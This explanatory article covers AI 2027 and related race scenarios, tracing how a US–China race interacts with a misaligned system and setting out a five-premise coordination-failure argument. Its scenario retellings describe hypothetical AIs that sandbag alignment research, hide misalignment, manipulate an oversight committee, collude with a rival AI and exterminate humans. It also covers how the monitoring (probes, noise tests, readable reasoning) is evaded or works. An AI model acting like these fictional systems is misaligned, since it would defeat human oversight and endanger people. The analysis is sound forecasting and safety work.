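# Two-actor AI races in fast-takeoff scenarios such as AI 2027

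## What the scenarios are and the terms they use

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025, several forecasters described in unusual detail how a race between one American project and a close Chinese rival might go if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI. The best known of these accounts is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published online in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and by the end of 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, trails it by about two months. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their leading system is working against them, the people in charge have to choose between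 slowing down and staying ahead.

*AI 2027* describes a race with very fast progress and a clear front-runner, where a single pursuer is enough to make stopping look like losing. This may seem surprising, because a project with a clear lead would seem fairly safe and able to stop and check its work, unlike one in a crowded race where some rival is always level. Whether the scenario is believable depends on several separate claims about technology and politics, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

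### Why anyone writes a forecast as a story

A scenario exercise is a dated, step-by-step story of how events could unfold, which its writers use to test and communicate a forecast. Public bodies sometimes write several at once, which lets planners consider different futures without betting on one. For example, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced four "reference scenarios" relevant to the European Union's standing in 2040. It recommends such scenarios as a practical aid for making decisions in turbulent and uncertain conditions.

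The AI Futures Project took the riskier approach of publishing one storyline, with two endings, as its best guess. Its members complain that claims about the future of AI are often too vague to turn out wrong. They say that writing out the full scenario made them notice questions they had not considered and sometimes changed their minds about how likely a step was. Dated predictions also let readers check years later who was right. They call the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but think it is worth attempting for the same reason that the American military games out a conflict over Taiwan. Before publication, the AI Futures Project conceded that any forecast this specific would be inaccurate and aimed for the most accurate story it could tell at that level of detail.

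A tabletop exercise is similar to a scenario, but it is played as a game in which people take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems and decide in turn what each does. One team might play the United States, another China, and others developers such as Microsoft or Baidu. The advantage over writing a scenario alone is that other people make the choices, so whoever plays the President may well do something the writer would never have written down. The AI Futures Project sets its game in a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) arrives in 2027. The game can help show how people might behave once AGI exists, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the organisers chose that date in advance.

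### The vocabulary

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a *fast takeoff* takes about a year or less. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from an AI that can do the job of the best human coder (March 2027) to superintelligence (December 2027) in nine months.

The passage is that quick because AI does AI research. Forecasters measure the speedup with an *AI research progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier already includes time spent waiting for experiments to run. It covers only better algorithms, which the AI Futures Project counts as about half of recent AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, or "compute", so a multiplier of 10 in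 the story speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

A *lead* is the calendar time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. DeepCent, for example, is two months behind OpenBrain. A lead in months is hard to interpret because the two companies do research at different speeds. In August 2027 DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, so two months of DeepCent's work produces about twenty months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human pace, which OpenBrain could match in under a month. (This assumes that both companies would go equally fast without AI help, which overstates DeepCent's speed because it has fewer chips.) A two-month lead in the middle of a fast takeoff can therefore separate systems of quite different kinds, whereas in 2023 it would have separated two fairly similar chatbots.

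A world is *near-unipolar* when one project leads and at most one rival is within a few months of it. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies start out three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and their July 2027 releases only approach what OpenBrain had in January, so DeepCent is the only close rival. The term describes positions in the race, not shares of resources. In August 2027, OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent about 10%, while American companies together have 70%, so firms that are out of contention hold much of the compute.

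*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals other than those its developers meant to give it. For example, if developers reward a model for honest reports but the graders cannot tell an honest report from a plausible one, training may produce a model that is very good at writing plausible reports. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse by where the harm originates. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the system may work as designed, whereas in misalignment the system causes harm despite its developers' good intentions.

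Misalignment is *adversarial* when the system knowingly works against its developers, for instance by sabotaging the research that would expose it. Developers have long tolerated models that flatter their users, but a model that sabotages safety tests is a more serious problem because developers rely on those tests to detect misalignment.

A *coordination failure* is an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, two governments may both prefer a joint pause to a race, but race because neither will pause alone. Grey and Segerie point out that this can happen even when everyone agrees on the problem. They class coordination failures and race dynamics as "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers more likely or more severe. That description fits *AI 2027* fairly well, because flawed training gives OpenBrain a misaligned system and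 the rivalry mostly affects what people do once they suspect the misalignment.

The phrase "for all parties" matters in that definition. If one side would do better by racing and winning than under a joint pause, the race is not a coordination failure, even if it is a calamity for everybody else. Calling it one assumes that winning with a misaligned system would leave the winner worse off than a joint pause would. A joint pause needs *verification*, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement, such as having inspectors count the chips in a datacentre.

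### How the authors put AI 2027 together

Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to do governance research at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when the scenario was published. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft in a livelier style.

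Kokotajlo had published a similar year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. When announcing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) recalled that he had meant to continue the earlier forecast all the way to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The AI Futures Project grants that the 2021 forecast got many things wrong. The group says its correct predictions, made more than a year before ChatGPT, included the rise of models that write out their reasoning, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. This is the group's own assessment, but anyone can check it against the published forecast.

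The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or technical AI research. Many of the scenario's numbers are based on separate forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

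AI 2027 mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2026. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so progress departs from those trends, and the authors say their uncertainty grows substantially. During 2027, the scenario goes from systems that can mostly do a research engineer's job to systems that surpass people at everything. The authors thought this improvement could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

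The two endings also carry different weight as forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, the team wrote the race ending first, without steering towards any particular outcome, and it finished in human extinction. The team then added the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point. In their notes, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. So the race ending is what they found most plausible, and the slowdown ending is the likeliest way they could find for humans to stay in control.

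Neither ending is a recommendation. The authors say emphatically that they are not describing a future in order to bring it about, as forecasters sometimes do, and that they hope the events do not happen. They think slowing down is the better choice at the branching point, but they reject many of the other decisions their characters make on either path.

The date in the title has caused confusion. In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 was its members' most likely year for AGI when the scenario was published, but that their medians were somewhat later. So none of them was claiming that AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and spread nearly all of the rest over the following two decades. 2027 would then be the most likely year, even though AGI would be much more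 likely to arrive after it. The team has since revised its dates.

### Three relatives

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, before founding an investment firm focused on AGI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays that runs to 50,000 words and 165 pages (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). The series is more an argument with dates than a story. Aschenbrenner starts from two trends, the growth of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency. He estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude (a little over threefold) a year. He adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

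After that, he expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude per year, a decade of progress amounts to five orders of magnitude, or a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency. He also expects the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner's rival to the United States is China, which he takes more seriously than many people in the industry did at the time. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he describes how China could catch up by building power stations and datacentres faster than the United States can, and by stealing either the algorithms or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He hopes for an American lead of around two years and fears a lead of two months. *AI 2027* shares much of this setting, but its purpose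 is nearly the opposite, since Aschenbrenner is advising the United States to win the race and to offer China a deal once it is clear that China cannot win.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is a story in the ordinary sense. It begins early in 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Self-improvement loops then produce a far more powerful model, U3, which soon automates research inside the company that built it. People worry about its goals and about internal reasoning that nobody can read, but their worries go largely unheeded because commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense. U3 is in fact misaligned and hides it. It reaches superintelligence and gains covert control of its creators' infrastructure. Competition is an important outside pressure in the plot, but the central contest is between U3 and the people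 who made it.

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025) differs from the two-actor scenarios because it involves several companies and no single lead settles the outcome. Laine describes how the future might go if current trends in AI continue, with AI spreading through the economy over fifteen years. He published the scenario on his blog in three parts, which cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030 and 2030 to 2040. Like Kokotajlo's team, he deliberately made it extremely specific.

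| Scenario | Serious competitors | Size of the lead | From automated research to superintelligence | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Two, OpenBrain and DeepCent | About two months | About nine months | Company leaders and senior US officials | Extinction if they race; control by a small committee if they slow down |
| Aschenbrenner | Two blocs, the US with its allies and China | Undecided: two years if things go well, two months if they go badly | A year or less | The US government | A deal on American terms, if the lead is long enough |
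| Clymer | One company in focus, with rivals in the background | No set figure; close enough to discourage caution | Within a story of about two years | The company, until the AI has control | AI takeover |
| Laine | Several | No decisive lead | Years | Many companies and governments | No single climax; the story runs to 2040 |

The table makes its rows look more alike than they are. The last entry for AI Futures Project is a forecast that branches, while the last entry for Aschenbrenner is a policy he would like his government to adopt. Only *AI 2027* follows two named competitors from start to finish, so most of the detail the two-actor argument needs has to come from it. Aschenbrenner provides a second version of the same setting, and Clymer mainly provides a second account of people continuing despite their own doubts.

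The scenarios are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both used to work at OpenAI. Groups that write AI scenarios also consult one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, showed its drafts to an independent panel of experts and sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and is itself a competitor in the race, has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 to support its view that democracies must lead in AI. When several scenarios agree that the race will be between the United States and China, some of that agreement comes from people in the same few circles reading each other's work.

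## What happens in AI 2027 and where its two endings divide

The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to October 2027, when a committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI system that may be working against it. By then, the rivalry with China has been influencing American decisions for months, sometimes as people's stated reason for hurrying and sometimes only because everyone is already in a hurry.

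### From mid-2026 to the leaked memo

Late in 2025, OpenBrain decides to focus on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. China is not yet much of a threat. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, some smuggled and some made domestically, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, the American lead in AI helps prompt China to build the rival project that later makes that lead feel unsafe. China's leader, identified only as the General Secretary, distrusts software companies and would rather build factories. In mid-2026 the hawks in his party convince him that China cannot stay out of the race, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. The companies start by sharing ideas, and within a year the best researchers work in a single group led by DeepCent. Most new chips go to a guarded complex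 at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

Chinese intelligence believes it can steal an OpenBrain model perhaps once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so it has to choose between stealing early and waiting for a better model. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The President has just decided against nationalising OpenBrain, because his advisers from the technology industry told him it would destroy what made the company valuable. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan complex off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

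In March, OpenBrain changes how its next model, Agent-3, reasons, and this matters a great deal later. Today's language models reason by writing text, which researchers can read, but each token (a word or part of a word) carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers, back into itself. These vectors can carry over a thousand times more information than a token, which lets Agent-3 reason for longer, but people cannot read them. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

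China has no direct part in this decision. OpenBrain adopts the method because it works better, and competition matters only because the company's whole strategy depends on faster research. AI 2027 reports that, as of its publication, no leading company was known to have used such a method in its best models, and suggests that the gains were probably still too small to justify the training cost. It also says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, because people would notice misalignment much more easily.

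OpenBrain's safety team then tries to align Agent-3 and cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Agent-3 appears to fabricate results less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. The general attitude at the company is that the methods seem to work and that the burden of proof is on anyone who doubts them.

In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department starts requiring security clearances for everyone who works on its models, as a measure against Chinese spies. The company sidelines or dismisses several kinds of people, including staff who sympathise with AI safety, whom it fears might become whistleblowers. The measure therefore also removes some of the people most likely to object if something goes wrong.

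By August 2027, the White House understands that AIs are doing most of the AI research. Defence officials worry that a rival with a six-month lead could leave its opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar. They draw up plans to give OpenBrain the datacentres of trailing American companies, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty and note that large datacentres are at least hard to hide.

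China wants such a treaty because it is losing. It is now only two months behind but has much less compute and expects the gap to grow. Its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The only reason AI 2027 gives is that the Americans would rather lengthen their lead than negotiate, though an offer from the side that is behind could also look like a stalling tactic.

In September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, Agent-4 pursues research progress and influence, and treats the company's rules as constraints, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

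Agent-4, the AI under suspicion, also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. The company gave it that job because it is a superhuman hacker and because the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme.

The safety team more or less catches Agent-4 anyway, though AI 2027 considers it very plausible that in reality nobody would. The team asks the company to suspend Agent-4 until the team can run more tests, and to have the older Agent-3 design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that stopping alone could give China the lead and with it control over the future.

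### The case before the committee

In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and one American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. China is publicly asking for a pause while Americans cite China as the reason they cannot pause. China is not neutral, since Chinese propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn the American public against AI.

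The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead, it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage OpenBrain jointly.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They have three kinds of evidence:

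- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so this looks as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly.
- Probes, which are crude detectors of what a model is thinking about, keep picking up thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.
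- The team has built deliberately misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. So the fact that Agent-4 passes its safety tests says little about it.

They add that years of progress are now happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the probes give false alarms, and that Agent-4 has an innocent reason to think about takeover because alignment research is part of its job. They say the misaligned test models show only that OpenBrain would miss a scheming system, not that it has one. Even if Agent-4 is misaligned, they argue, it can hardly do much harm on secure datacentres with Agent-3 monitoring it.

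They also argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead over China unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

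DeepCent affects this debate mainly by raising the standard of proof. Without it, OpenBrain's closest competitors would be American companies roughly six months behind. A month of extra tests would use up fairly little of its lead, and circumstantial evidence would probably be enough to justify them. With DeepCent two months behind, a month of tests uses up half the lead, so people who are unsure about the evidence have a reason to wait for something more conclusive before supporting a delay. Agent-4 is working to prevent them from getting that evidence.

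The story splits at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The members have heard the same arguments and seen the same evidence in both endings, and switching two of the ten votes would reverse the result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down partly to public pressure and partly to the members' own fear of misalignment. Both factors are also present in the race ending, so the scenario doesn't explain why the results differ.

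### The race ending

After the committee votes to continue, the chief executive offers a compromise. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its models should behave and does a little retraining with a new technique. The warning signs disappear and the leaders are happy to believe they have dealt with the problem, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and has become more careful. The company continues to ignore the safety team's urgent memos.

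Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem, because it must build a more capable successor that shares its aims. It settles on a simple goal for Agent-5, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-5 is running inside OpenBrain. It is better at office politics than any group of people, and it shows the committee reassuring evidence and hides anything alarming. The committee is fairly easy to persuade, because its members had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. They give Agent-5 more freedom to act.

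China's General Secretary then offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. DeepCent is now three months behind, and he sees that the United States might soon be able to overthrow his government. His safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that the systems are misaligned. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

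In October the Americans could not stop because China was too close. By November their lead has grown by a month, which should have made it easier to stop and test Agent-5, but they treat it as a reason to press on. AI 2027 says December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control of their future.

In 2028 the AIs use the rivalry to their advantage. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and in Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same case about the Americans. Generals who dislike taking humans out of the loop accept it because of the supposed threat. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, have secretly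 agreed to support each other against the humans. DeepCent-2 worked out what Agent-5 was doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's position.

By 2029 the United States and China have built up frightening arsenals, and they make peace. Their AIs propose the treaty's central term, that both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace the chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same. But the treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, which prefer not to fight each other.

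The joint agreement that seemed unlikely in October 2027 is signed about two years later, with monitoring, but by then it cannot help people because the AIs have written it to serve their own interests.

Consensus-1 waits before acting because it values success over speed. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and they trust it more with each week that passes without incident. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expanding factories, it kills nearly all of them and hunts down the survivors.

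### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to message each other in English, which people and weaker AIs can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Until then, about ten people with relevant experience had been working on the problem inside the project.

The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand an AI's internal workings and has been hiding this so that it could use the knowledge to make the next system loyal to itself. The company's leaders now have the proof they lacked, and they shut Agent-4 down. The committee could not have had this proof in October, because the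 team needed the slowdown to find it.

Agent-4 puts up surprisingly little resistance for a system that runs the company's network security. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, differs from *AI 2027* on two key points, the shutdown of Agent-4 and OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, two of which are now only a month behind.

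The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English, so people can follow its thoughts and would soon notice any serious plotting. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4. It speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The researchers can try one training method after another and read Safer-1's reasoning to see which goals each method produces. By January 2028 this has given them Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. The AI Futures Project calls its technical assumptions in this ending optimistic.

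All this slows OpenBrain down. It spends October training a model that is worse than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. To protect the American position, the President carries out a plan that officials drew up in August. He uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him power over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives cooperate in return for seats in the merged project, partly because they have much less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. OpenBrain ends up with five times as much compute as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is slowly pulling ahead again.

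The merger frightens China, which in December 2027 expects to fall hopelessly behind. It therefore wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but settle on none, mainly because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in.

DeepCent now faces the choice that OpenBrain had in October. It has heard about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a cheap, quick way to align the model. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking, and DeepCent picks a method that seems right to everyone in the room. The method fails, as OpenBrain's quick fixes do in the race ending. OpenBrain's caution has not made DeepCent's model any safer, and the compute merger has made it even harder for DeepCent to be careful.

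In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3, the next model, what to do. It describes three courses:

- The United States can hold its AIs back and let China overtake it.
- It can race hard for an overwhelming advantage, at the risk of a war that might go nuclear.
- It can make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time for caution.

Safer-3 predicts that more time would lower the remaining risk of losing control of its successors, but the President chooses to race. So the "slowdown" in this ending lasts only a few months, and the people in charge turn down a further one before superintelligence arrives.

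In April, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more capable than the best humans in every field. The safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) seems to hold up, and tests suggest that the team's methods would catch a system that was working against the team. But AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests, and if the team has made a mistake, it cannot find out until it is too late. Some of the researchers beg for more time but are refused, because DeepCent is close behind and the United States must win.

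This is close to the situation the committee faced in October 2027. People again have doubts they cannot settle, and the rival is again the reason for going ahead. The researchers are better placed this time, having spent six months on alignment with many more people and a model whose thoughts they could read, but they still have to trust evidence they cannot fully check. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, so their hurry does no harm. If it had been misaligned, the same decision could have led to an outcome much like the race ending.

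The United States also struggles to make its rival believe a warning. At a summit in June, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run some American-designed tests on their own machines, and the model passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, but the discussion makes no progress.

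In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it does not care about China. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and that DeepCent-2 will not interfere if the Americans want to overthrow the Chinese government. They also write a generous peace treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty.

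The enforcer is again a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which runs on new chips that can run nothing else. Each side gradually replaces its old chips and lets the other watch. If China broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of America's. Neither side needs to trust the other, and a few hidden datacentres would not change the result. According to the AI Futures Project, a treaty like this is possible only once someone knows how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. In both endings that knowledge comes too late for a human agreement in 2027, and in the race ending only the AIs have it.

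Pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. As a result of China's haste, its own AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows. Similar events happen in other countries, and most of the world joins a federation that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

### The committee in charge and what the authors would prefer

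People survive in the slowdown ending, but very few control the AIs. After the merger, the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The committee must approve any change to the AIs' instructions, and its orders override everyone else's. Some of the people involved have fantasised about taking over the world. Members can read each other's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for them to plot against one another.

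The rivalry with China largely explains how the committee gained so much power. The President merged the American companies to protect the lead, which also removed every domestic competitor that might have kept OpenBrain in check. When the opposition's candidate argues in the 2028 election that Congress should control the AIs, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The public mostly accepts this, and the Vice President wins.

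*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". The word "irreversible" is a little stronger than the original. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee could not keep all the hard power while leaving democracy mostly alone, because people would eventually notice and demand the power back. The committee might then split, with some members appealing to Congress, and control might spread from there to the public. Or it might use its AIs to end democracy, probably for good. The AI Futures Project finds both futures plausible and suspects the members would have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before anyone outside knew about it.

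AI 2027 recommends neither ending. The authors describe the slowdown ending as one where people muddle through with luck, intense technical work and decent people winning the power struggles. In 2025 they added that many people, including Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something like it. Private conversations gave them the impression that most people at the leading companies did not expect to need a slowdown at all.

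In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the plan it does support in another scenario, *AI 2040*. The group calls this one "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries advance slowly and openly, which would also spread power more widely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

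## The argument that coordination failure survives a fast takeoff

A joint slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* would help only if a lack of coordination is a large part of what goes wrong in *AI 2027*. That is an unusual claim about a fast takeoff. Writers who blame an AI catastrophe on poor coordination usually describe many actors and years of gradual change, while those who expect a fast takeoff usually describe one project that fails at a technical problem. *AI 2027* has a takeoff of months and one clear leader, yet the disaster happens partly because two sides cannot stop together.

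### Why coordination failure usually comes with a slow takeoff

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow loss of control. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure, so an AI system that runs a police force might become very good at lowering the number of reported crimes but not nearly as good at preventing crime. Over the years, systems like this take over more of the economy and government, and people lose the ability to steer them. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Some countries slow their use of AI, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

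Competition is even more central in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In one of his stories, companies start using AI to manage their staff. Companies that hold back lose business, so automation spreads until machine-run firms trade mostly with each other and use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch then retells the story with AI replacing the engineers before the managers, and it ends the same way. He calls this process agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who takes which step, and robust because it continues if one participant drops out, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it.

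In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments have less reason to look after anyone, and leaders who resist the change lose out to leaders who go along with it. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability or any plotting by AI systems, even if every system did what its designers intended.

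The same pairing appears in more general work on AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as "multi-agent" and says that no single agent or defining event causes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts the gradual accounts with the rapid takeovers in older work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others.

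There are two sensible reasons for the pairing. First, fewer actors matter when takeoff is faster. Christiano says that his story assumes fairly broad use of AI, which becomes less likely as progress gets faster. If one company's system goes from ordinary to overwhelming before anyone else has anything comparable, the company has nobody to coordinate with. Second, a slower takeoff gives people more chances to notice and fix a technical fault. A story in which they fail to do so for ten years needs a reason, and competition is an obvious one, but a story that lasts nine months needs only one fault that nobody notices.

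A fast takeoff has only one serious actor if the leader's lead is long compared with the takeoff. In *AI 2027* the lead is much shorter than the takeoff, so OpenBrain faces a rival throughout. Christiano thought a fast takeoff would leave the basic problems much the same but move them inside a single AI lab.

Critch had already described fast coordination failures between two states. In his "flash war", two countries each build an AI system to detect an attack by the other and retaliate automatically with everything the country has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The malfunction is deadly only because each country was threatening the other, and Critch points out that the same war can be both an accident and a result of those threats. In *AI 2027*, the danger instead comes from the leader's own system, and the threat from abroad is a reason to keep using it.

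*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to superintelligence because whoever gets there first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this advantage for the sake of argument. It depends on capabilities jumping very quickly, because if they improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own or step in before the leader finished. But a rapid jump is also the case in which, in theory, developers are most likely to lose control, and a race pushes them to build the system before they can adequately control it. So if Katzke and Futerman are right, a state has good reason to race only when takeoff is fast, which is also when racing is most dangerous.

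### The argument in five premises

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and does not set it out as an argument. Stated as one, it needs five premises:

1. Automated research shortens takeoff to months, but the leader stays only a few months ahead.
2. At least one rival is close enough, and trying hard enough, to overtake the leader if the leader slows down.
3. Warning signs appear before people lose control, and people could use extra time to act on them.
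4. The people in charge of the leading project refuse to take that time because they fear the rival.
5. The two sides cannot agree on a mutual slowdown before it is too late.

If all five hold, a fast takeoff with one project clearly ahead still ends in a catastrophe that both sides could have avoided by slowing down together.

All five premises are empirical. How much AI speeds up research and how far ahead the leader gets are questions about technology. Whether a close rival exists depends on particular companies and countries, and people can partly check it today. The premise about warning signs combines two technical claims, that misalignment leaves traces and that a few more months of work would help. The last two premises predict how people will behave under pressure. Evidence can't settle whether "coordination failure" is the right name for the result, because that depends on what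 counts as a cause.

A coherent story in which all five premises hold shows that such a catastrophe is possible, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks a fast takeoff with a clear leader leaves no room for coordination failure. It does not show that the catastrophe is likely. That would require each premise to be likely given the ones before it. If each had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, all five would hold about a third of the time, and at 60% each, about 8% of the time. A low figure would not be very reassuring, because there are other ways to fail. For example, if no warning signs appeared, people could lose control of an AI system without anyone having refused to coordinate.

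The warning signs also have to be moderately strong. If they are too weak, nobody has good reason to slow down, and the catastrophe is mainly a technical failure. If they are overwhelming, the leaders may stop despite their fear of the rival. The evidence against Agent-4 is between these extremes, since it alarms the safety team but leaves the executives room for doubt. A real company might not find even that much evidence, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how much effort or expertise the leading company would put into looking for it.

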